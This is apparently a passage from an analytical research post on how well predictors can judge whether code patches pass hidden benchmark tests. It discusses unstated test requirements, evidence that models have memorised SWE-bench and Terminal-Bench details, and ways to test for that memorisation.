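Under the upper estimate, a perfect judge of correctness would match the verdict only about 76% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "pass". A predictor could therefore understand the code very well and still have low accuracy on these benchmarks.

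### Predicting what test authors will check

The disagreement rate isn't the error floor defined earlier, because a predictor can also consider what the tests are likely to contain.

Suppose a function must return some placeholder text for invalid input. Ten choices are equally reasonable, but the test accepts only the one in the developers' fix, so a correct patch has a 10% chance of passing. Someone who judges only whether the patch is correct would predict "pass" and be wrong 90% of the time. Someone who knows that these developers usually test exact return values would predict "fail" and be wrong 10% of the time, even without knowing which text the test requires.

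Knowing what developers usually test also helps when the hidden tests miss a bug. A reader may notice that a patch would crash on a numeric password but expect the developers to test only ordinary passwords. "Pass" is then the better prediction, which would have been right for all 25 Django patches.

Aggarwal and Hu's results suggest how useful such knowledge could be. On the top 30 submissions, a predictor that answered "fail" for every flagged task and "pass" for every other task would be right about 83% of the time without reading any patches. A perfect judge of correctness would be right 76% of the time under the upper estimate. However, the models that flagged the tasks had read the tests. A predictor without the tests would have to recognise from the description and the repository that a test was likely to be strict.

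A verifier can't guess every unstated detail that hidden tests require, but many are easy to guess. In the four tasks with false flags, nearly all the top submissions matched an unstated requirement, probably because most programmers would make the same choice. A verifier trained on past verdicts could learn such conventions, but they might not apply to a project that follows different ones.

### Memorised tests and details

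OpenAI found signs of memorisation when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one Django task required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1. Django's public release notes contain this information, so a model can learn what a test requires without having seen the test.

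*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) measured more systematically how much models remember of SWE-bench Verified. Models answered questions about each task before seeing the repository, and human experts checked the answers for correct details that the prompt hadn't yet revealed. Every model showed clear signs of having seen more than 65% of the tasks and could recall specific content from the patch or the tests for more than 18% of them.

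*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a musical harmony task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The hidden test checks four vocal ranges that the instructions don't mention. When researchers asked the model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges. General musical knowledge might explain part of the match, since textbooks give typical ranges for each voice.

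Evidence that memorization raises scores is weaker. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, models saw the first 40% of a section of a reference patch and tried to write the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 27 sections exactly, but its own solutions to the same requests contained only 20% of those lines on average. Solutions that closely resembled the reference patches had a pass rate within a few percentage points of those that resembled them least. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found little similarity between passing solutions and reference patches on its own tasks.

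Those two comparisons would detect a model that copied whole patches. They are less informative about verdict prediction, because remembering one string can be enough to predict a verdict correctly. A model that remembered only `0-0-0` from the Django date task could write a completely different fix, or correctly predict that the obvious fix would fail.

In the earlier example of 1,000 patches, 200 depended on an unstated detail with two equally likely options, so even the best reasoner would make 100 errors. If a model remembered the detail for 18% of those 200 patches, it would know the answer for 36 of them and avoid 18 errors on average. This would raise the highest possible accuracy from 90% to 91.8% with no improvement in reasoning, and the gain would disappear on a project the model had never seen.

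Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models to supply the unstated details from the issue, with and without the repository, and comparing models released at different times. If a model trained before the developers wrote their fix can supply a detail, it must have inferred or guessed it. If only later models can, they more likely memorized it, although they may also be better at guessing.

Changing the tests would check more directly whether a predictor remembers the published ones. Researchers could replace the required `0-0-0` with the submitted values, make similar changes in other tasks and run the patches again. A predictor that sees neither set of tests and relies on general habits should do about equally well on both, as long as the new requirements are as natural as the old ones. One that remembers the published tests would do worse on the altered set.
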